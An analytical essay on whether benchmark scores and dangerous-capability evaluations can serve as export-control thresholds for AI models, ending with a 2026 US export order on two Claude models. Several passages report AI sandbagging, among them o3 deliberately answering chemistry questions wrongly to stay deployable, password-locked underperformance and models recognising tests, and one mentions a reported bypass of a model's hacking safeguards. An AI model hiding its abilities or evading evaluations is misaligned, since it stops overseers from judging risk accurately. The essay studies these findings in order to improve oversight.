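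Even the cheaper tests used by Hobbhahn and colleagues leave little room between neighbouring models. In their ranking, GPT-4o scored 0.99 and the next model down, Mistral Large, scored 0.94. By the formula, that gap equals about three correct answers on the 198-question GPQA-diamond, where the standard error is about seven questions. They found that random errors of about 5 percentage points in the scores changed the order of only about one pair of models in 23. That is reassuring about the ranking as a whole, but a legal cut-off matters most to the models closest to it, and their order is the most likely to change.

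A developer could also exploit the randomness by testing a model several times and submitting the lowest score. If the 52% model takes three separate 100-task tests, there is about a 67% chance that at least one score falls below 50. Officials can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance or by doing the testing themselves.

Officials can also decide which mistake they would rather make. They could cover every model unless the test shows with 95% confidence that its true success rate is below 50%. On 100 tasks, a model would have to score 41 or lower to be exempt. Few dangerous models would get through, but the rule would cover a model with a true rate of 45% about three times in four, which is tolerable if the only consequence is a month's review.

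### Test conditions

Sampling error shrinks with a longer test, but a longer test does nothing about the choice of conditions. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hacking task on each attempt. If it gets $n$ independent attempts, its chance of solving the task at least once is

$$1 - 0.9^{n}$$

which is 10% for one attempt, 41% for five and about 88% for twenty. With a cut-off of 50%, the model would be well below the line if the rules allowed one attempt and above it if they allowed seven. The weights are the same in each case.

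An official can't tell from a single-attempt score how much a patient attacker could get out of a model. A model that scores 10% because it always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest will still score 10% after twenty attempts, while a model that has a one-in-ten chance on every task will score much higher. The many-attempt score is usually more relevant for hacking, where attackers can retry, but the single-attempt score may be more realistic for a task where a failed attempt alerts the victim.

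To standardise test conditions, Hobbhahn and colleagues specify that models should reason step by step, get no worked examples, and in most cases take each test three times. A model acting as an agent gets a command line, a Python tool and a file editor. They do not ask for the best possible setup, because their method only compares models. This is reasonable for a law about which models are the most advanced. But a control on a dangerous ability should be based on how much the model can do for someone who works hard at it, so testing with a modest setup would put the threshold in the wrong place.

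Hobbhahn and colleagues' own data show how much test conditions can affect a score. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3, came 31st out of 33, while V3 came fifth. R1 kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. They point this out and call their data a proof of concept. But under the tiered procedure, R1's score of 49.9% on MMLU-Pro would have cleared it at the first step, and a regulator who did not know the model's reputation might not have noticed the mistake.

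### Training to the test, and under it

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. The model may then repeat an answer it has seen rather than work one out, so its score overstates its ability.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam gave models the text of a bug report and asked which file contained the bug, without showing them the code. Accuracy reached 76% on SWE-bench Verified but did not exceed 53% on software projects outside the benchmark. Some of the difference may come from general familiarity with popular projects. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory.

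A contaminated score makes a model look stronger than it is, so it mainly causes an export rule to cover models that should fall below the threshold. Developers trying to stay below the threshold will be more interested in lowering their scores. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid developers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower their scores, and would rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch violations. They also expect reputation to help, because lower scores make a product look worse to customers.

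That deterrent works for tests of mathematics or coding but not for tests of hacking, where a low score loses a developer few customers and may even be good publicity. Moonshot publicised its efforts to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking, and those efforts seem to have been honest, but another developer could get a low score with a model that can still hack. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues trained models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects unless the prompt contained a password. The models still did well on general tests.

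The model may also lower its score without the developer's help. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, described such a case in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). OpenAI's o3 model read a document stating that a model would not be deployed if it scored above 50% on a chemistry test. In some runs, it then deliberately answered questions wrongly. The scenario was artificial, but the 50% limit closely resembles a legal cut-off that a model could learn about from its training data.

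Inspectors can sometimes detect when a model is hiding abilities. In AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to hide abilities and another team tried to identify those models, but could not do so reliably. The second team's best method was to train a suspect model briefly on a correct answer, which usually restored the hidden ability. But this also improved some models that had not been trained to hide abilities, and it requires access to the training process that an outside inspector may not have.

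### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. This can happen quickly. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

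Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark once the top three models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. Under that rule, one model scoring 97.6% would not be enough to retire a benchmark unless officials decided that errors in the questions put the real ceiling below 100%. HumanEval, one of the four tests behind their formula, may have been saturated by May 2025, three months after the date of their example.

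A fixed cut-off can remain valid after a benchmark saturates: if a score of 50% indicates a dangerous capability, a model that scores 97% is still above the cut-off. But the regulator can no longer tell a slightly dangerous model from a far more dangerous one, and has no room to raise the cut-off. CyScenarioBench had the opposite problem in 2025, when every score was zero. A benchmark gives useful information only while models' scores are in the middle of its range. On FrontierMath's Tier 4, models passed through that range in little more than a year.

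Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore want officials to review the benchmarks, cut-offs and procedures every six months, which is far faster than the export control regimes work. Each time a test changes, officials would also have to find the score on the new test that is equivalent to the old cut-off. They could estimate it by running the same models on both tests, much as Ho and colleagues did to build their combined scale. The estimate would be approximate, and any developer near the cut-off would have reason to dispute it.

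### Absolute and relative cut-offs

An absolute cut-off covers every model that scores above a fixed level on a fixed test, while a relative one covers models that score close to the current best. The order's classified threshold could be either. The EU's definition is relative, and so is the phrase "state-of-the-art" in the August framework.

Like a compute threshold tied to the largest training run, a relative cut-off keeps the number of covered models small but removes controls from models that are as capable as before. In February 2025, nine of the 33 models that Hobbhahn and colleagues tested scored at least as high as GPT-4o. By July they thought that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference model. Their table includes neither, but it does include o1-preview, an early version of o1. If officials had raised the cut-off to o1-preview's score, seven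 of the nine models would no longer have been covered.

The August framework applies before release, so the relative test matters most for developers who are a little behind. Mythos Preview was clearly state of the art in April 2026. If another company builds an equally good hacking model a year later, when the best models are far ahead, that model may not count as state of the art. The company could then release it without a review, even though attackers could still use it against an unpatched hospital network.

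The best defence of a relative cut-off is that controlling an ability achieves little once everyone has it, which export officials have long accepted. But a "state of the art" cut-off doesn't distinguish between an ability that is available to everyone and one that a rival has merely matched. If Anthropic and OpenAI both have a model that can break into banks, and both keep the weights on their own servers, the government can still restrict both. The case for lifting controls is much stronger when the rival model is open-weight.

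ECCN 4E091 did make the distinction, because only better open-weight models would have raised its threshold. A benchmark would have worked better for that purpose than training compute. With one, officials could have excluded any closed model that scored no higher on a hacking test than the best open-weight model.

An absolute cut-off has the same problem as the computer controls of the 1990s, because the number of ordinary models that exceed it grows each year and exporters press officials to raise it. If officials do, it becomes a relative cut-off that lags slightly behind the market.

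### From test tasks to real harm

Even an accurate, uncontaminated score measures performance only on the tasks in the test. In August 2025 METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real programming tasks. The agent's code passed the projects' automated tests 38% of the time. METR's reviewers then read the work and judged that none of it was good enough to accept without changes. Some lacked documentation, and some was poorly tested or untidy.

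The gap between benchmark scores and real-world performance is probably smaller for hacking than for ordinary programming, because an attacker does not need tidy code. An exploit that gives complete control of a machine in a test will often do the same on a real machine running the same software. But the attacker must also choose a target, get past its defences and avoid notice, and a benchmark that tests flaws one at a time measures none of that. A test on a simulated network comes closer to a real attack, though the network may have no security staff watching for intruders.

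The gap is much wider for biological weapons. A model can answer every question on a virology exam without enabling a reader to grow a virus, because laboratory work also requires physical skill and materials. Conversely, a model with a mediocre score might be very good at explaining why a particular experiment keeps failing, which could be the help a novice needs most. To find out how much a model helps, researchers have to compare how far people get with it and without it.

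## Evaluated dangerous capabilities as the threshold

The largest AI developers already choose safeguards by asking whether a model can do, or help somebody do, a particular dangerous thing. They describe the ability in a sentence or two, such as helping a science graduate make a biological weapon, and call the description a capability threshold. Evaluators look for the ability in several ways, and the developer takes on certain duties if they find it or, under some policies, if they cannot rule it out. Benchmark scores are part of the evidence, but no single score is decisive. An export control could work the same way, with a licence requirement as the duty.

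### Compute, capability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from compute thresholds and from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. For example, a risk threshold might cap, in percentage points, how much a model may raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage.

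Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000, and consider a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are best in principle, but that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to depend on these thresholds. They also worry that developers would have a reason to underestimate the risks. They would keep training compute as a first filter and let capabilities decide which safeguards a model needs. The risk threshold then helps set the capability threshold. Analysts trace the paths from a model to the harm and look for the capability level at which the risk would exceed the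 limit.

A simplified example shows how much this asks of the analysts. Suppose that $N$ groups try to build a biological weapon each year, that each has a probability $p_0$ of succeeding without AI, and that a model multiplies that probability by $u$. The expected number of extra attacks a year is

$$N p_0 (u - 1)$$

If $N$ is 10, $p_0$ is one in 1,000, and society will accept one extra attack every 1,000 years, then $u$ can be at most 1.1. If $p_0$ is instead one in 10,000, $u$ can be as high as 2. How capable a model may be therefore depends on numbers that nobody knows to within a factor of ten and that cannot be found by testing the model.

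### The wording of a biological threshold

The table paraphrases the thresholds that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set for help with biological weapons.

| Developer and version | Who gets the help | What the model helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and also deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
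| OpenAI, April 2025 | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, in a set of reference scenarios |

The three thresholds are similar, but the same model could cross one and not another. A model that helps a graduate produce a pathogen, but not spread it, might meet OpenAI's description but not Anthropic's. DeepMind classifies people by their resources rather than their training. Its wording is also close to a risk threshold, because expected harm depends on how many people would try to cause it.

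OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic gives no baseline for known weapons, but in a separate threshold for novel ones it suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. A fixed date matters because if evaluators compared each model with the one before it, small gains could add up to a large one without any single model crossing the threshold. An export official might still want to compare a model with what is currently available, since refusing a licence achieves little if the buyer can download something equally useful.

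Thresholds for hacking involve similar choices. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. The announcement does not define "many" or "hardened". The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the lower level, High, vague and points out that it requires automation, although a model might greatly help human hackers well before it could replace them.

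The duties vary too. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy went further, committing the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

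GovAI counts these frameworks among the foundations of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But California requires large developers to publish their thresholds and lets each one choose the wording, and an export control could not leave the wording to developers. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, with changes to its thresholds for novel weapons and automated research. That is sensible for a company that is still learning, but an exporter could not plan around a legal definition that changed so often.

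### How an evaluation works

An evaluation starts with a threat model, an account of who might do the harm, how, and what stops them now. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. One concerns people with basic training who want to make a known weapon. The other concerns a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs that wants to develop a new one and, without a model's help, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A test on novices gives little information about the second threat, because such a team lacks the specialist's judgement.

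The evaluators then choose tasks. They can't ask anybody to make a weapon, so they use harmless laboratory work, written plans, or questions about the steps where attackers usually fail. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined attempts by experts to get dangerous help, a trial on a virology protocol, a trial on a whole catastrophic scenario, and automated tests matched to each threat model. Automated tests are easy to repeat but leave out the human user. Trials with people are slow and usually small.

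The evaluators then try to elicit the model's best performance, because poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. They give it tools, time and repeated attempts, and they use a version that does not refuse. Using that version is essential for an export control, because someone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

If the fear is that a model will help people cause harm, evaluators measure uplift, the difference between how well people do with the model and how well similar people do without it. If the fear is that the model will act alone, the usual comparison is the time a human expert would need for the same task.

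Finally, somebody has to weigh the results, which often disagree. For Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Significant help alone does not cross the threshold, because the definition requires the model to substitute for the scarce specialist. Deciding whether it does so also requires a specialist.

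In a review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR argues that Anthropic's finding rests mostly on the model's failures of judgement and ideas in sessions with human testers. The sessions may have involved fewer than ten experts, and just three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

### Biological uplift in a real laboratory

Between June and August 2025, the research group Active Site ran one of the largest controlled trials of biological uplift, published in 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The group randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet for hands-on tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

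Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group. People with AI also tended to get further in tasks they did not finish. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

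This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists in a few weeks, but weak evidence about smaller effects. Even if AI had doubled the rate of completing the whole sequence, a trial of this size would have detected the difference less than a third of the time. In the earlier example, the permissible factor was 1.1 or 2 depending on how often attackers succeed without AI, and the range from this trial includes both.

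A few months earlier, Anthropic had found a much larger effect in a different kind of trial, in which small groups had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with a version of Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. The two results are compatible because someone with a much better written plan can still contaminate the cell cultures. Which trial should decide a licence depends on the threat model. The laboratory trial is closer to the danger from an isolated novice, while the planning trial may be more relevant to a group that already has a trained technician.

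### A government test of network attacks

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) is a government evaluation of models acting alone. The institute built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. It counted how many steps each of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, completed.

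With a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, averaged 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no special skill to get that improvement, only money for more computation. An evaluation therefore shows only what a model can do at a given budget, and an attacker may spend more than the evaluator did.

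In April 2026, AISI ran Mythos Preview through the same simulation. It was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the true rate of complete success could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. This uncertainty hardly matters for a capability threshold, because one success is enough to prove that the model can complete the attack.

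The simulation had no defenders watching for intruders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended networks by itself, but declined to say whether it could get into well-defended ones. A licensing officer would have difficulty using this finding to decide whether the model met a threshold that referred to hardened targets, as OpenAI's does.

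### Ruling an ability out

Like other tests of models, both studies give much stronger evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. AISI's results with larger budgets show how easily evaluators can stop testing too early.

Developers have responded to this by acting when they cannot rule out a dangerous capability, without waiting for proof. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It applied its strictest security to the model and paused work that did not yet meet the new standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. A separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models,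 was part of the reason. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the work it monitors.

A "cannot rule out" standard protects against weak tests, but it covers more models as they improve, because dangerous abilities get harder to rule out. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach the High level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). This was reasonable, since its scores on one hacking exercise had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. As an export rule, though, the standard would eventually cover nearly every leading model, including some that lack the dangerous ability.

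### Results that come after the weights

Evaluators need a trained model to test. By the time anyone learns that the model is dangerous, the developer has already paid to train it, and a thief could already copy it.

Developers can reduce the delay by testing partly trained versions and by acting on the trend, as OpenAI did. The weakness also matters less for exports than for rules about development, because an exporter needs the answer only before sending the weights abroad. For a closed-weight model, there is usually time for at least the automated tests. Trials with people take longer. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, and the results came out the next year, when developers had already replaced the models in the trial. A licensing system that waited for evidence of that quality would always be deciding about old models.

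### Models that recognise tests

AISI reported in October 2026 that newer Claude models more often said they were being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, lists as a limitation of its assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or hide an ability, as OpenAI's o3 did in some runs of the chemistry experiment.

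The problem is most serious for tests of what a model will choose to do. Export controls mainly concern ability, since the worry is what a foreign user could do with the model. In a test of ability, the evaluator tells the model to try as hard as it can, and an exploit that works proves the ability whether or not the model knew it was being tested. But a model that recognizes a test might hide what it can do, which is one more reason to distrust a negative result. Evaluators can only partly compensate by making tests more realistic or by briefly training the model to reveal its abilities.

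### Abilities that nobody tests for

An evaluation starts from a threat model, so it finds dangers that somebody has already imagined. It may also miss a well-known danger if the policy has no threshold for it. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None covers hacking, even though Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability.

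That case offers some support for evaluation, because Anthropic tested for hacking and acted on the result even without a formal threshold. Experts who probe a model freely may notice things that a fixed set of tasks would miss, and a developer that controls access can watch for unexpected uses after release. This works as long as the people making the decision may act on whatever they find. Under a control list, however, an ability that the list does not mention needs no licence unless a catch-all control applies.

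### A threshold met by expectation

A case in November 2026 that did not involve weapons showed how much these findings depend on judgement. There are two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The first is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase and seems likely to produce more.

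Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, if more computation and better algorithms normally make training nine times more effective each year, doubling the rate would make it 81 times more effective in a year.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that one set of indicators pointed to acceleration of less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR's staff saw the private version before METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. They calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version's figures, thought the public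 wording understated the acceleration, and found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by 15 July. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that date was low.

In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 means training becomes 76 times more effective in a year, compared with 81 times at the threshold. No method in this field can distinguish between the two. METR's separate estimate for the period since October 2025 was also about two, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives its range as roughly 1.3 to 3. In the same example, that range means training becomes between 17 and 729 times more effective in a year.

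Informed people read this evidence differently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the METR and Anthropic researchers closest to the question leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it by July.

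In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors ahead of its sale of shares, Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in its published assessment of Mythos 5.2, it had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

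There is a good case for deciding this way. Zinner argues that benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them will act late. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. Direct tests had also become less useful because the company's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are getting harder to measure.

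But outsiders cannot check the decision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could speed up other developers. Forecasts for future models were part of what METR could not describe. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. Outside review has still been useful. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse. In November, despite the redactions, METR could tell the public that the August wording was too reassuring.

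### Who would make the finding

Exporters can classify a valve themselves because engineers who measure it correctly will agree on its size. But two developers could honestly disagree about whether the help shown in an uplift trial was "significant", and the more cautious one would lose sales. The threshold for automated research would be even harder to use. It describes a company's rate of progress, and Anthropic met it without finding that any particular model had, so an exporter would have no item to classify.

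One reply is that officials should make the finding. Medicines regulation already works in a similar way. A company runs the trials, and the regulator judges whether the benefits justify the risks. Export officials also use judgement when they decide on a licence or send an is-informed letter. The need for judgement is therefore compatible with a licensing system, but not with one in which exporters apply a list themselves.

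Government evaluators would need access to the model, enough computing power to test it thoroughly, and specialists who are already scarce. They would also have to work faster than the US drug regulator, which aims to decide on an ordinary application in about ten months. Anthropic announced at least four Mythos models between April and November 2026.

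## The 2026 US export order on two named Claude models

In June 2026, US officials made a finding of this kind themselves. Three days after Anthropic released two new models, the Commerce Department ordered the company not to let any foreigner use them without a licence. Officials published no threshold or test results and withdrew the order 18 days later. The United States had never before used export controls to restrict specific commercial AI models.

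### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

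The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had also approved the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The government then learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way past the safeguards. The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused, as summarised in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

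At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main sentence, under which Anthropic needed a licence, "until further notice", to export, re-export or transfer either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. That term covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, so the order also applied to some of Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

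Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Britain's AISI lost access while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

Two weeks later Lutnick partly relented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes a second letter, dated 26 June, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees, and to organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the annex "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged.

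He withdrew the whole order on 30 June. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the final letter cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how Anthropic releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious use. Commerce can bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change.

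| From | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | A few Glasswing partners | The public |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Approved US organisations, as Anthropic restored their access | No customers |
| 1 July | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion | The public |

### The two legal grounds

An ordinary catch-all control applies when the exporter knows about a forbidden use. With an is-informed letter, the government provides that knowledge by telling the exporter about a risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that Commerce had often sent such letters to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China, sometimes as a first step towards a public rule. Unlike those letters, the one to Anthropic named two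 products and no customer.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick relied on. One is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, set out in *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It lets BIS tell a company that "specific exports" need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military intelligence agency in one of a named group of countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

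Officials had some reason to worry about those agencies, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding a factual basis. But the rule poorly suits a ban on every foreigner. BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, and the applicant must include everything it knows about the military-intelligence use. If the rule is read literally, Anthropic would have had to apply on those terms to serve a law firm in Toronto, even though it would have had no military-intelligence use to report.

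The other provision is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which concerns emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The provision's text, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, expressly allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", which fits an is-informed letter.

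However, the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection calls for an interagency process with a public comment period. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed the technology and whether a control would slow its spread. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). He was contrasting is-informed letters with licence applications, which other departments review. That contrast does not explain how the two models became identified technology.

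Section 4817 also bars Commerce from using it to control anything described in section 1702(b), a part of sanctions law that protects "informational materials" such as publications. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats this protection as one that limits sanctions and is missing from the export regulations, but section 4817 applies it to controls on emerging technology. Whether a chatbot's answers are informational materials is unsettled, and one litigant argued that they are.

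### Remote access as an export

Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers, so foreign customers sent questions and received answers. Commerce therefore had to treat access to a running model as an export. For 17 years, BIS had declined to treat access to other online services that way.

In an advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that renting out computing capacity over the internet is not subject to the export regulations, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer. It added that the provider need not ask about the customer's nationality, which Anthropic would have had to check in 2026. A provider still needed a licence if it knew that its service would help with certain missile projects or with chemical or biological weapons.

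The second opinion, from January 2011, concerned "deemed exports". Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* (deButts, 2014) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found no deemed export of customers' data when a foreign employee maintains the servers that hold it. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same approach to software that customers use online without downloading. It found "no export of software", even when a foreign government used restricted encryption software this way.

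These opinions favour Anthropic but don't settle the matter. Each was a reply to one company's question, based on the facts that company gave. The provider in the 2009 case could not see what its customers were running, whereas a model generates the answers itself. BIS also wrote in 2014 that "there may be export of technology in this context". Commerce could argue that an answer explaining how to attack a computer network is an export of technology, even if the use of the model is not.

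Rozenshtein sets out three things the order might have controlled. The weights are the most clearly controllable, but a control on them would have reached only Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might need to repair the safeguards. The model's answers could count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use something the regulations already cover. Access to the running model is the broadest reading and has the least support in earlier practice. Lutnick's letter named the models but did not mention particular answers. Mayer Brown adds that he did not identify any controlled item that the models were necessary for.

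*Harvard Law Review* considers another argument Commerce could make, based on distillation. If a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, then giving access to the model might amount to releasing it. The objection is that engineers can also, with difficulty, reverse-engineer a compiled program into something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs. Distillation may be the better of the two arguments in practice, because the US agencies later accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 partly on data from Fable 5. But that supports controls on bulk use of a model by foreign developers much more than a ban on a single question from a foreign employee.

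Congress had already considered giving BIS clear authority. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that under existing law export controls "do not apply to remote access of items", according to his office's *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (2026). The bill then went to a Senate committee. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked the power it used in June. The bill is reasonable evidence of what legislators believed, though Congress sometimes passes a law to clarify an existing power rather than to create a new one.

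### The customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose, California, company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Its software is built on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the order aside. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also raised the exemption for informational materials.

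Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from the law firm that represented Legion, confirms that the suit was dismissed after Anthropic restored access. The case ended without a ruling on any of these issues. No court has decided whether remote use of an AI model is an export, so Commerce could send a similar letter on the same theory.

### A hazard in the model and its safeguards together

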